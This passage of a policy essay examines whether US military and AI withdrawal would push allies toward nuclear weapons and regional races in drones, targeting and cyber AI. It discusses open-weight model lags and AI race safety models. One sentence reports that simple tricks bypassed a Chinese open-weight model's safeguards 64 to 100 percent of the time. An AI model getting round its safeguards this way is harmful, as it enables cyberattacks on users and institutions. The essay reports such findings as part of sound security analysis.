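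The Ford administration threatened to withhold loans for a nuclear power station and warned that it might reconsider the whole alliance. It also urged France and Canada not to sell South Korea sensitive equipment. In January 1976 Park gave up the French plant, and by the end of the year he had suspended the weapons project.

Jimmy Carter then tested the South Koreans' restraint by moving to withdraw American ground troops, as he had promised during his campaign. In 1977 he announced that they would leave over four or five years. Members of Congress, American generals and the Japanese government objected, and new intelligence estimates showed that North Korea's army was much larger than Washington had thought. Carter suspended the plan in July 1979, after about 3,000 troops had left. Some South Korean weapons research probably continued until Park's death that October, and his successor ended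 most of what remained.

Debs and Monteiro attribute South Korea's nuclear restraint to renewed American guarantees. The dates only partly fit that explanation, because Park abandoned the French plant under American threats a year before Carter took office promising to withdraw more troops. The guarantees may better explain why South Korea did not start again in the 1980s. Both the threats and the guarantees depended on an American presence, however. Washington could threaten to end the alliance because the alliance still existed and about 40,000 American soldiers were in the country.

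South Korea's case supports Monteiro's expectation that losing protection makes allies want the bomb, and shows that even a small loss may be enough. South Korea began its programme while it still had a treaty with the United States and hosted an American division and American nuclear weapons. The case is weaker evidence about a complete withdrawal, in which Washington would have had to rely on trade, loans and supplies of nuclear fuel to change Park's mind.

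The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980, but Taiwan never built nuclear weapons. It had begun weapons research in the 1960s, after China's first nuclear test. The United States forced it to stop in the late 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of secret work. Debs and Monteiro argue that Taiwan was so much weaker than China that it could not risk losing the limited American support it still had.

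### What guarantees do on average

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Other results are less consistent. According to Debs and Monteiro, one study found that stationing American troops in a country had no effect on whether it acquired nuclear weapons, but that stationing American nuclear weapons there made acquisition less likely. In his case studies, by contrast, Alexander Lanoszka identified fear of American troop withdrawals as a crucial motive for seeking nuclear weapons in South Korea and Taiwan.

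Debs and Monteiro's theory offers one reason for the disagreement. If protection makes some allies less willing to build a bomb but helps others finish one, an average across all allies may hide both effects. The selection problem described earlier can also make guarantees look less effective than they are, because the United States tends to protect the countries most likely to want nuclear weapons. With only ten nuclear states in history, reclassifying one or two can change a result.

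The estimates also compare protected states with unprotected ones, whereas a withdrawal would remove protection from states that have it. Germany and Japan have built their armed forces and diplomacy around a guarantee for about seventy years, while a country that has never had one may have built its own around doing without.

### Has American dominance started any programmes?

Michael Beckley pointed out in the roundtable of Wohlforth and colleagues that every country that had ever sought nuclear weapons began during the Cold War, mostly because of local threats. If minor powers sought the bomb out of fear of the sole superpower, some should have started new programmes after the Soviet Union collapsed. Beckley added that many states with a great-power ally had also at least considered the bomb during the Cold War, because they feared the ally would abandon them.

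Monteiro replied that most of the minor powers at odds with Washington, namely Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, already had programmes in 1991. After that, they could no longer find a great-power patron, which made a bomb more valuable but also more dangerous to pursue. Of the four, only North Korea succeeded. The United States invaded Iraq, Libya gave up its programme soon afterwards, and Iran had just accepted limits under threat of military action when Monteiro wrote in 2015.

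Beckley's claim has at least one likely exception. Syria was building a secret reactor with North Korean help when Israel destroyed it in 2007, and American intelligence officials believed construction had begun around 2001. Even so, his objection weakens part of Monteiro's theory. The theory can explain why the United States fought over these programmes, but American dominance did not start most of them. Iran revived its nuclear work in the 1980s while it was fighting Iraq, and Iraq's rivals included Iran and Israel.

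The benefit of withdrawal may therefore be small. If states want the bomb mainly because of local enemies, American withdrawal would remove only a secondary motive for US adversaries to build one, while depriving US allies of their main safeguard.

### Would a few more nuclear states matter?

Mearsheimer and Walt accept that "a few vulnerable states might seek their own nuclear deterrents" if the United States reduced its guarantees. They consider this undesirable but tolerable. They write that ten states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1945, and that the bomb has not turned weak countries into great powers or let them blackmail their rivals. They expect all-out efforts to prevent proliferation to be costly and probably unsuccessful.

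They also argue that offshore balancing would limit proliferation better than the present strategy, because the United States would stop overthrowing foreign governments and fewer of them would fear it. As evidence that the present strategy fails, they cite the growing arsenals of India and Pakistan, North Korea's bomb and Iran's progress. None of these four countries had an American guarantee at the time, so the examples are weak evidence about whether guarantees restrain allies.

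The opposing view is that the danger is greatest before a new weapon is ready. A bomb would shift power unusually far and fast, which gives an enemy the motive for preventive war described earlier. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Syrian reactor in 2007, and fear of a future bomb helped cause the American attacks on Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025.

Counting only the ten states that built nuclear weapons leaves out these attacks on nuclear programs. Most of the ten were too strong to attack without heavy losses or had a powerful ally, and a state abandoned by its protector might have neither. If Taiwan began building a bomb without American support, China would have strong reason to attack before it finished.

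Secrecy would not help much. Debs and Monteiro note that no state in such a position has hidden its programme until the bomb was finished, and they consider success highly improbable with modern surveillance and inspections. Even so, suspicion of a hidden programme can be enough to lead an enemy to attack.

Mearsheimer and Walt may well be right about a world in which the new arsenals already exist. Their argument is less convincing for the years while states are still building them, and it depends on which states those are. Japan, an island country with strong air and naval forces, would be hard to stop. Poland would have to build its weapons next to Russian troops in Kaliningrad and Belarus.

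### South Korea and Japan in 2026

South Koreans support nuclear weapons much more than their government does. A Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 adults from 25 to 27 August 2026 found 65 percent in favour and 30 percent against (김, 2026, *우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성*). Support was 78 percent among voters of the conservative opposition and 60 percent among those of the governing Democratic Party. A week earlier, South Korea and the United States had finished their main annual military exercise, which President Trump had ordered sharply reduced (詹, 2026, *韓國民調： 65%支持擁核、近半認同李在明收回「這個」*).

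Similar majorities have appeared in South Korean polls for more than a decade, including years when the alliance looked secure, so the two events may not be connected. In the same August poll, 70 percent thought their own armed forces were stronger than North Korea's, and only 39 percent thought the North might start a war. Many respondents may therefore want the bomb for status or as insurance. The question also did not mention the likely drawbacks. In 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed South Korean experts and officials, who know those drawbacks better, and only about a third favoured building the bomb.

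South Korea's government has repeatedly ruled out nuclear weapons because of the threat of sanctions, and President Lee Jae-myung still wants both Koreas free of them, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026). In May 2026 the government published a plan for at least three nuclear-powered submarines, the first due to launch in the mid-2030s. The submarines would carry conventional weapons, and their reactors would use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb. In a survey reported in The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026), 58 percent of Americans supported the submarines, but 71 percent opposed a South Korean bomb.

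In November 2025, Washington agreed to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment of uranium and reprocessing of used fuel for civilian purposes. This is more relevant to nuclear weapons than the submarines, which are a military programme but not a nuclear weapons programme. South Korea has no plant for either enrichment or reprocessing. If it built them, it would have the hardest part of a weapons programme in place, under international inspection, and would need less time to build a bomb if it later decided to.

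Japan is technically closer to building nuclear weapons but politically further from doing so. It owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, though most of it is in Britain and France. Since 1967 its governments have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Japanese media reported in November 2025 that Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae was considering a change to the last promise that would make it easier for American nuclear weapons to enter Japan. In December 2025 an unnamed official in the prime minister's office said that Japan should have its own bomb, and the government responded by reaffirming its policy.

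Whether Japan or South Korea keeps from building nuclear weapons also depends on whether the other does. A US survey covered by Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, found that support for the bomb in either country could rise quickly if the other got it first.

### Europe's search for another umbrella

European governments have responded to doubts about American protection mainly by asking for French and British protection. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should pursue opportunities related to nuclear weapons, and his government opened talks with France. In July Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe.

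On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron offered other Europeans consultations and a part in French nuclear exercises under the name "forward deterrence". Germany agreed to a joint high-level group that month, talks with Poland began in July, and Finland followed in October, according to Савенко's *Франция предложила Европе ядерное сотрудничество и оставила последнее слово за Парижем* (2026). Hindustan Times' *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check* (2026) reported that ten European countries were working with Paris by late October. Denmark's prime minister was due in Paris in early December to sign a letter on deterrence, according to Euronews' *Макрон примет премьера Дании Фредериксен для подписания письма о «усиленном сдерживании»* (2026).

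Some of this cooperation is already happening. Höller (2026) reports in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* that a French Rafale jet able to carry nuclear weapons stayed briefly at the German air base of Nörvenich. The plan also includes new infrastructure, early-warning links and intelligence sharing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*.

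Macron's nuclear policy does not give Germany or Poland nuclear weapons or a say in using France's. Macron has reserved that decision for the French president and has not said what would trigger a French response. French voters will choose his successor in 2027, and *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (2026), a War on the Rocks commentary, warns that domestic politics could undo the policy before it is established.

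The French offer also works best if the Americans stay. *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (Center for Security Studies, 2026) concludes that the offer's success depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements, which rely on American weapons. *The Archipelago and the Umbrella* (Stokes, 2026) warns that poor coordination between Paris and its allies could itself add to anxieties about American nuclear protection. Britain's submarines carry missiles from a stock it shares with the United States, so a complete American break with Europe would eventually weaken British nuclear protection too.

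Poles or Germans might still want a bomb if they only half believed in French nuclear protection. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, that protection could even shield a national weapons programme, as American support shielded Pakistan's. France would presumably try to prevent this by threatening to withdraw its protection, as the United States did with South Korea.

| Country | Official position in 2025–26 | Practical steps | Main barriers to a national bomb |
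| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | No nuclear weapons | Plans for conventionally armed nuclear submarines | No enrichment or reprocessing plant, risk of sanctions, imported reactor fuel |
| Japan | Keeps its non-nuclear principles | None towards a weapon | Strong public opposition, imported reactor fuel |
| Poland | Wants more allied nuclear protection | Talks with France | No power reactors, little nuclear industry, Russian forces nearby |
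| Germany | Relies on NATO and consults France | Joint group and exercises with France | 1990 treaty banning German nuclear weapons, no working power reactors |

All four belong to the NPT. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and a government that had just lost its American guarantee could easily make that case. The 1990 treaty that settled the terms of Germany's reunification has no such exit clause, and Moscow, which signed it, could treat a German bomb as a breach. Washington worked hard to prevent a West German bomb during the Cold War, partly because American leaders feared that Soviet alarm over one would draw them into a war.

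There is no open evidence of a weapons programme in any of the four countries, which have so far publicly gone no further than debates, consultations and civilian or naval projects. But all four still have American guarantees, even if they doubt them, so their restraint does not show what they would do after a complete withdrawal. South Korea would probably be the first to reconsider. It has a nuclear-armed enemy, an advanced nuclear industry and a public that already supports building nuclear weapons, and it started a weapons programme once before, when the United States withdrew a single division.

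## Would withdrawal by a state that leads in AI leave regional AI races behind?

Monteiro's account of withdrawal is about troops, alliances and nuclear weapons, but his reasoning should also apply to artificial intelligence (AI). If states that lose protection have to arm against their neighbours, they will probably use AI wherever it makes their forces stronger. This would become a regional AI race if rival states sped up their development or military use of AI in response to each other.

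A state leads in AI when its developers and government have the most capable AI systems and the most computing power to run them, as is the case for the United States today. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* repeats a 2025 estimate that the United States had roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, against about 10 percent for China. Such a state could withdraw access to its AI systems and computing power as well as its soldiers.

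### What the leader could take away

Losing a security guarantee would matter most. An ally would have to replace foreign soldiers and aircraft quickly, and uncrewed weapons are among the cheapest ways to do that. *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament approved about €536 million in February 2026 for several thousand AI-guided strike drones, the country's first large order of this kind. Germany placed this order while it still had its American guarantee, and a state without one would probably buy more. Drones that can defend a border can also attack across it, so a worried neighbour would have reason to respond.

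The leader could also stop sharing intelligence and helping with cyber defence. American satellites and analysts help allies find targets and detect missile launches. When the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, Ukraine had no full replacement ready. Allied cyber agencies also cooperate closely. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

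An ally that lost this help would have to find the weaknesses in its networks by itself. The AI tools that find such weaknesses work just as well on other countries' networks, so the ally's neighbours could not easily tell whether it was preparing to defend itself or to attack.

Access to AI models would be the quickest thing to withdraw. Most of the best models run in data centres that American companies control, and foreign users reach them over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the American company Anthropic, which then took both offline for everyone. DW described the allies' shock at an American "kill switch". The models returned on 1 July.

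The order also covered countries that have defence pacts with the United States. The Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera report, quotes President Macron calling the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist". Anthropic had earlier let 200 institutions in 15 countries use a previous model to look for security flaws. The Edge Singapore linked the cut-off to President Trump's wavering commitment to NATO. This suggests that a government already unsure of American protection may treat a technology decision as further evidence of whether that protection is reliable.

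The June order was a three-week interruption by a leader that remained engaged, so it is poor evidence of what allies would do if they lost access for good. That same month, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models for cyber defence (The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). A week later, the United States expanded Pax Silica, its AI partnership with friendly governments (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*).

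A ban on selling chips would take effect more slowly, because an ally could keep using the chips it already owned. The ally would fall behind over several years, or buy from China.

A state that replaces lost access to AI is less likely to provoke a response from its rivals than one that replaces a lost security guarantee. If Japan trained its own model to replace an American one in hospitals and offices, its neighbours would have little to fear. They would have a reason to respond if the model improved Japanese weapons, codebreaking or cyber operations.

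### Using AI in war and building the best models

States can compete to use AI in war without competing to build the most capable models. Military uses include software that steers a drone when the enemy jams its radio link, systems that sort sensor data and propose targets, and programs that find flaws in an opponent's networks. Much of this software runs on modest hardware or uses models that anyone can download, so dozens of states could take part.

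Building the most capable AI models takes enormous computing power. In the database that Poleg charted in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train leading models. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, cites research that only 32 countries have data centres suited to advanced AI development. American and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power on its own can match either country, though several together could keep some technological independence.

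*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that a 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Few of those countries have since produced models close to the leading ones.

A complete American withdrawal would be much more likely to leave behind regional races in drones, targeting and cyber operations than races to build the world's best AI models. South Korea, Japan, India, the Gulf monarchies and a group of European states are the most likely to try to build such models, because they have money, engineers or both.

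### National programmes in 2026

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced data-centre projects by the electrical power they would use, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Place | Large computing sites | Other parts of the national effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW announced | Open-weight models from local laboratories |
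| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW announced, in three projects | A state-owned AI company |
| India | 5 GW announced, in three projects | About 650 contracts with defence start-ups, not all for AI |
| South Korea | 4 GW announced, in two projects | Third in the world for notable AI models |
| Japan | Several hundred megawatts per site | Growing public investment in computing |
| Europe | 21 GW in total forecast for 2031 | A Swiss public model, German AI-guided drones |

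The South Korean ranking comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as Shimabukuro (2026) summarised it with ChatGPT's help. Ranjan gives the Indian contract figure.

Announcements are a weak guide to what companies will build, and Europe 2031 warns that projects of several gigawatts are riskier outside the United States and Europe. Even if all these projects go ahead, it expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to have only around 11 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade.

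A country may also host a large data centre without controlling it. The Emirati campus relies on American chips and partners. If the United States stopped supplying chips and software, the Emirates would still have the buildings and electricity but much less AI than planned. South Korea would be better placed because its companies make much of the advanced memory that AI chips need, though it too depends on foreign processors.

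Commerce explains most of these programmes better than fear of abandonment does. The Gulf monarchies have cheap energy and money to invest, and want income that does not come from oil. Baker Institute (2026) describes them as major players in a contest that people usually see as purely American and Chinese. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models companies' investment decisions and finds that the most important factor is how soon a site can get electric power, which is a concern about revenue rather than regional security.

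The dates support this reading. In March 2024, India approved a national AI programme worth more than 100 billion rupees. The Emirati campus dates from President Trump's visit in May 2025, so American engagement helped create it. South Korea chose five teams to build domestic models in August 2025. All three decisions came before the export order of June 2026.

Fear of dependence on the United States is easier to find in Europe and Canada. *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) connected the search for alternatives with Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's visit to Europe that September. A week after the export order, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European technology companies. Governments rarely arrange such contracts in a week, so the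 order probably did not cause them, but it gave their supporters a strong new argument.

Europeans want to depend less on Washington and have so far pursued this partly through joint projects. France and Germany do not appear to be building AI because they fear each other, so their efforts, like their joint rearmament, do not amount to a regional race.

More AI specialists may also stay outside the United States. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the last year. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country. But if the trend continues, a former ally that wanted to build its own models would find it easier to hire people.

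Rivalry plays a larger part in military programmes. Germany is buying AI-guided drones with Russia in mind, and South Korea has to plan for a threat from North Korea. The clearest case of two neighbours arming against each other is in South Asia.

### India and Pakistan since May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and attacked targets there on 7 May, calling the attack Operation Sindoor. Both sides used large numbers of drones during four days of fighting. Ranjan partly credits India's defence to Akashteer, a system that combines information from many radars and helps commanders direct air-defence weapons.

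General N. S. Raja Subramani, the head of India's armed forces, has since said that India must prepare for cheap drones, AI and space technology, according to Outlook India's *Modern Warfare Explained* (2026). Pakistan has relied more on imports. Its air force has Chinese J-10 fighters and Wing Loong drones and Turkish Akinci drones, according to Hindustan Times' *Cash-strapped Pakistan’s jet, missile display exposes reliance on China, Turkey* (2026).

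On 18 September 2026 the Turkish company Pasifik Teknoloji signed a three-year agreement with a Pakistani state company covering 100,000 first-person-view attack drones, which pilots fly using the onboard camera. The agreement provides for some production in Pakistan, according to Hasnain's *Beyond Conventional War*. The same day, Business Today's *Powerus Pakistan drone deal ups stakes* (2026) reported on another Pakistani drone deal and India's changes to its defences against drones. Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, had recently denied that his country was in an arms race with India.

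The denial is not very convincing for drones. Both countries learned from the same short war, and each is buying equipment to defeat what the other used. There is less evidence of a race in AI. A first-person-view drone doesn't need AI, although software can guide it through the last seconds of an attack if jamming cuts off the pilot. A buyer can add such software later, and someone counting the drones would not see which ones had it.

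Most of this evidence also comes from Indian writers with a stake in the subject. Hasnain is a retired general who commanded troops in Kashmir, and Ranjan is a civil servant who wants India to own its military software. Their writing is good evidence of Indian fears but weaker evidence about Pakistan's programmes. According to Hindustan Times' *Pakistan’s military build-up and the strategic test facing India* (2026), India still has the military advantage. India also has to prepare for China, so it would invest in these weapons even if Pakistan did not.

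American withdrawal caused neither South Asia's competition in AI-assisted weapons nor the fighting there in May 2025, so a regional contest of this kind can begin without it. An American exit would also leave other suppliers in place, because Pakistan buys most of its new equipment from China and Turkey.

Withdrawal could still make a crisis more dangerous. American officials pressed India and Pakistan to stop fighting in 1999 and again in 2025, though India denies that American mediation produced the 2025 ceasefire. If faster targeting and large drone attacks leave leaders less time to decide, losing an outsider whom both sides will talk to could matter more than it would have in 1999.

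### How quickly a state can catch up

A state that lost access to American models could turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

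The gap was only 64 days when the Kimi weights came out on 4 November. On this measure it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a single reading depends partly on when it is taken, and averages are steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

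The delay is longer for cyber operations. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached that figure for Epoch AI in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| What the researchers compared | How far behind open-weight models were |
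| --- | --- |
| Many tests combined, best model overall, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Many tests combined, best American model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Many tests combined, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed, 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyber operations, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found open models eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions but only four to six months behind on public tests, possibly because developers train their models on material resembling the public questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models. A government working with such a company could be further ahead of its former allies than public comparisons show.

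Even with a gap of six or seven months, many states can obtain dangerous abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model from Zhipu AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this only five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a supporting independent result, in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users.

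The spread of these models should make a race to use AI in war more likely. If two rivals can download the same cyber tools, neither can assume the other lacks them, and each has a reason to use them first. The advantage then goes to the state with more chips, better data and armed forces that can adapt quickly. Smaller models lower the cost further. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a model running on a home computer's graphics card could match the best models from a year or less earlier.

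Open-weight models also weaken the case for a country to build its own. A government that can get nearly the best model free, three or four months late, may not want to spend billions to have it sooner. But relying on foreign releases is risky. A country can keep using a model it has already downloaded, though Zhipu or Kimi's developer could stop publishing new ones, and Beijing could order them to. The best American alternative is about six months behind. A former American ally that fears China would be the least willing to run its armed forces on Chinese models, so it would have the strongest reason to pay for its own.

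### Do more competitors mean less caution?

If several abandoned states did try to build the most capable AI systems, they might make everyone less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which the first team to build a powerful AI gains an enormous advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

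The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, at an average cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

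*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With four teams it is 75 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

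| What the teams know | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 5, two teams | *µ* = 5, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the risk is much lower. More teams usually mean more risk, with an exception in the middle row, where teams know only their own capability. In that case, weak teams cut corners and strong ones do not. At *µ* = 5, a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams than when there are two, so the risk is slightly lower with five.

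The bottom row matters most for regional states, because outsiders now have a fair idea of who leads. In that row, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second-place team divided by *e*, so a third or fourth team well behind changes nothing. A Saudi or Polish programme that stayed far behind the American and Chinese companies would give those companies no reason to be less careful. A withdrawal would raise the risk in this model if it produced a new competitor close to the front.

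Withdrawal could also raise the risk of disaster by increasing enmity. A government that trusts the leading state does not much mind if that state wins the race, but one that the leader has abandoned may mind a great deal. With five teams, *µ* = 1, and no team knowing its own or its rivals' capabilities, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging projects instead.

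These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single finish line, that the first team to reach it takes most of the prize, and that more safety always reduces speed. The model also assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range, which is far from true of South Korea and the United States. It doesn't fit the military use of AI very well either, because a badly tested drone may kill its own side's soldiers or civilians without ending the contest for everybody.

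Later researchers changed some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single choice with many rounds of development and places the risk of a setback on the team that cut corners. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers may also find out that a product is unsafe and refuse to use it. Both changes give a developer selfish reasons to be cautious. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which makes losing the race less painful. A leading state could make a similar promise to its allies, but only if it stayed on good terms with them.

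Two models from 2026, both summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), are less reassuring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that an industry puts a larger share of the same resources into speed when it is split among more competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that share the risk of a disaster keep racing if the risk is low and stop if it is high, but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain.

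The finding by Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance reduces danger needs qualifying, because in their model the teams choose once and never have to trust one another. States that want to slow down together over several years must be able to see whether the others are doing the same, so secrecy becomes a problem.

Players in a simplified AI race experiment behaved much as these models suggest. They responded to their opponent's last move and chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). States that lost American models and chips would begin a race from behind. But individuals playing for small stakes are a rough guide to how governments behave, and a government that is very far behind may give up.

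### Why AI would be harder to watch than the bomb

Outsiders can estimate nuclear arsenals fairly well, but nobody can produce a similar count of Indian or Pakistani targeting software. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 190 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year before, and judged for the first time that India might have deployed 12 of them, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026).

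Only some parts of an AI programme are visible. Satellites can photograph the large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that a gigawatt data centre needs, but the same chips can serve a bank and a missile-planning unit on the same day. Observers can easily see drones on parade, but not the software that determines how well they fly through jamming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, so these programmes may become harder to observe as competition grows.

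Debs and Monteiro's warning about easily hidden weapons programmes therefore applies better to military AI than to nuclear programmes. But suspicion leads to preventive war only if the attacker also expects a large shift in the balance of power.

A first nuclear weapon changes the balance of power almost overnight, because an unfinished bomb is useless while a working one may permanently protect a state from invasion. AI has no equivalent threshold. Slightly better targeting software is useful immediately but gives only a slightly greater advantage. If open-weight models reach the same level within months, a rival can wait for them instead of starting a war. Steady competition is therefore more likely than a sudden attack. This would change if a state expected an AI system to give it a large lead that others could not copy, for instance by automating AI research.

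AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency can weigh uranium, put seals on equipment and check whether any material is missing, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy to another country in hours. Governments could let inspectors monitor the chips in very large data centres. This would help restrain a race to build the most capable models, but would do little about small military models that run on a laptop or inside a drone.

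A state that leads in AI has less power to stop another state's AI programme than Washington had to stop South Korea's nuclear programme in the 1970s. It can refuse to sell new chips, but it can't recover a model that the other state has already downloaded.

### When the leader stays and arms one side

An engaged leader can also start or speed up a regional race. In the earlier example, attacking a state that had no guarantor was worth 3. If an outside supplier gives the attacker better drones and targeting that raise its chance of winning from 60 to 80 percent, an attack is worth 5. Arming the defender makes an attack less attractive, but news of a future delivery can create a commitment problem.

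Outside support shifted the military balance in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan used drones bought from Turkey and Israel to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence, and it won back a large area in 44 days. It had wanted that territory since the 1990s, but foreign weapons and open Turkish support made an attack far more promising.

American policy in South Asia carries some of this risk. India agreed in October 2024 to buy 31 large American drones. StrategyPage's *India-Pakistan* (2026) describes a recent, open tilt towards Pakistan by the American president. If each country believes Washington may soon favour the other, American involvement gives both a reason to buy more arms. An engaged United States can attach conditions to its sales or refuse them, but China and Turkey can supply Pakistan without asking for restraint.

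The effect of withdrawal would depend on what the leading state had been doing in the region. In Europe the United States has mostly held its allies together, and its departure would remove a check on them. In the Gulf it supplies the chips that the new AI programmes depend on. An American withdrawal there could slow the development of advanced models but give Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Iran more reason to buy armed drones.

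## Could a state that leads in AI disengage safely?

If the United States withdrew, its former allies and their neighbours would probably compete over drones, targeting software and cyber weapons. Whether Americans could ignore that competition depends on how far ahead the United States is in AI and on whether the oceans still protect it. Monteiro's theory is of limited use here, because a large enough change in technology would end the unipolar world it describes.

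### Where the theory stops

Monteiro wrote that his argument would still hold after most changes in military technology, but he named two after which it would no longer apply. If nearly every country acquired weapons able to deter the United States, all minor powers would become major powers. The United States might then have so little use for its distant forces that calling the world unipolar would make no sense. If the United States instead became able to destroy every other state's means of retaliation in a single strike, hegemony might replace anarchy. He thought such a disarming strike unlikely.

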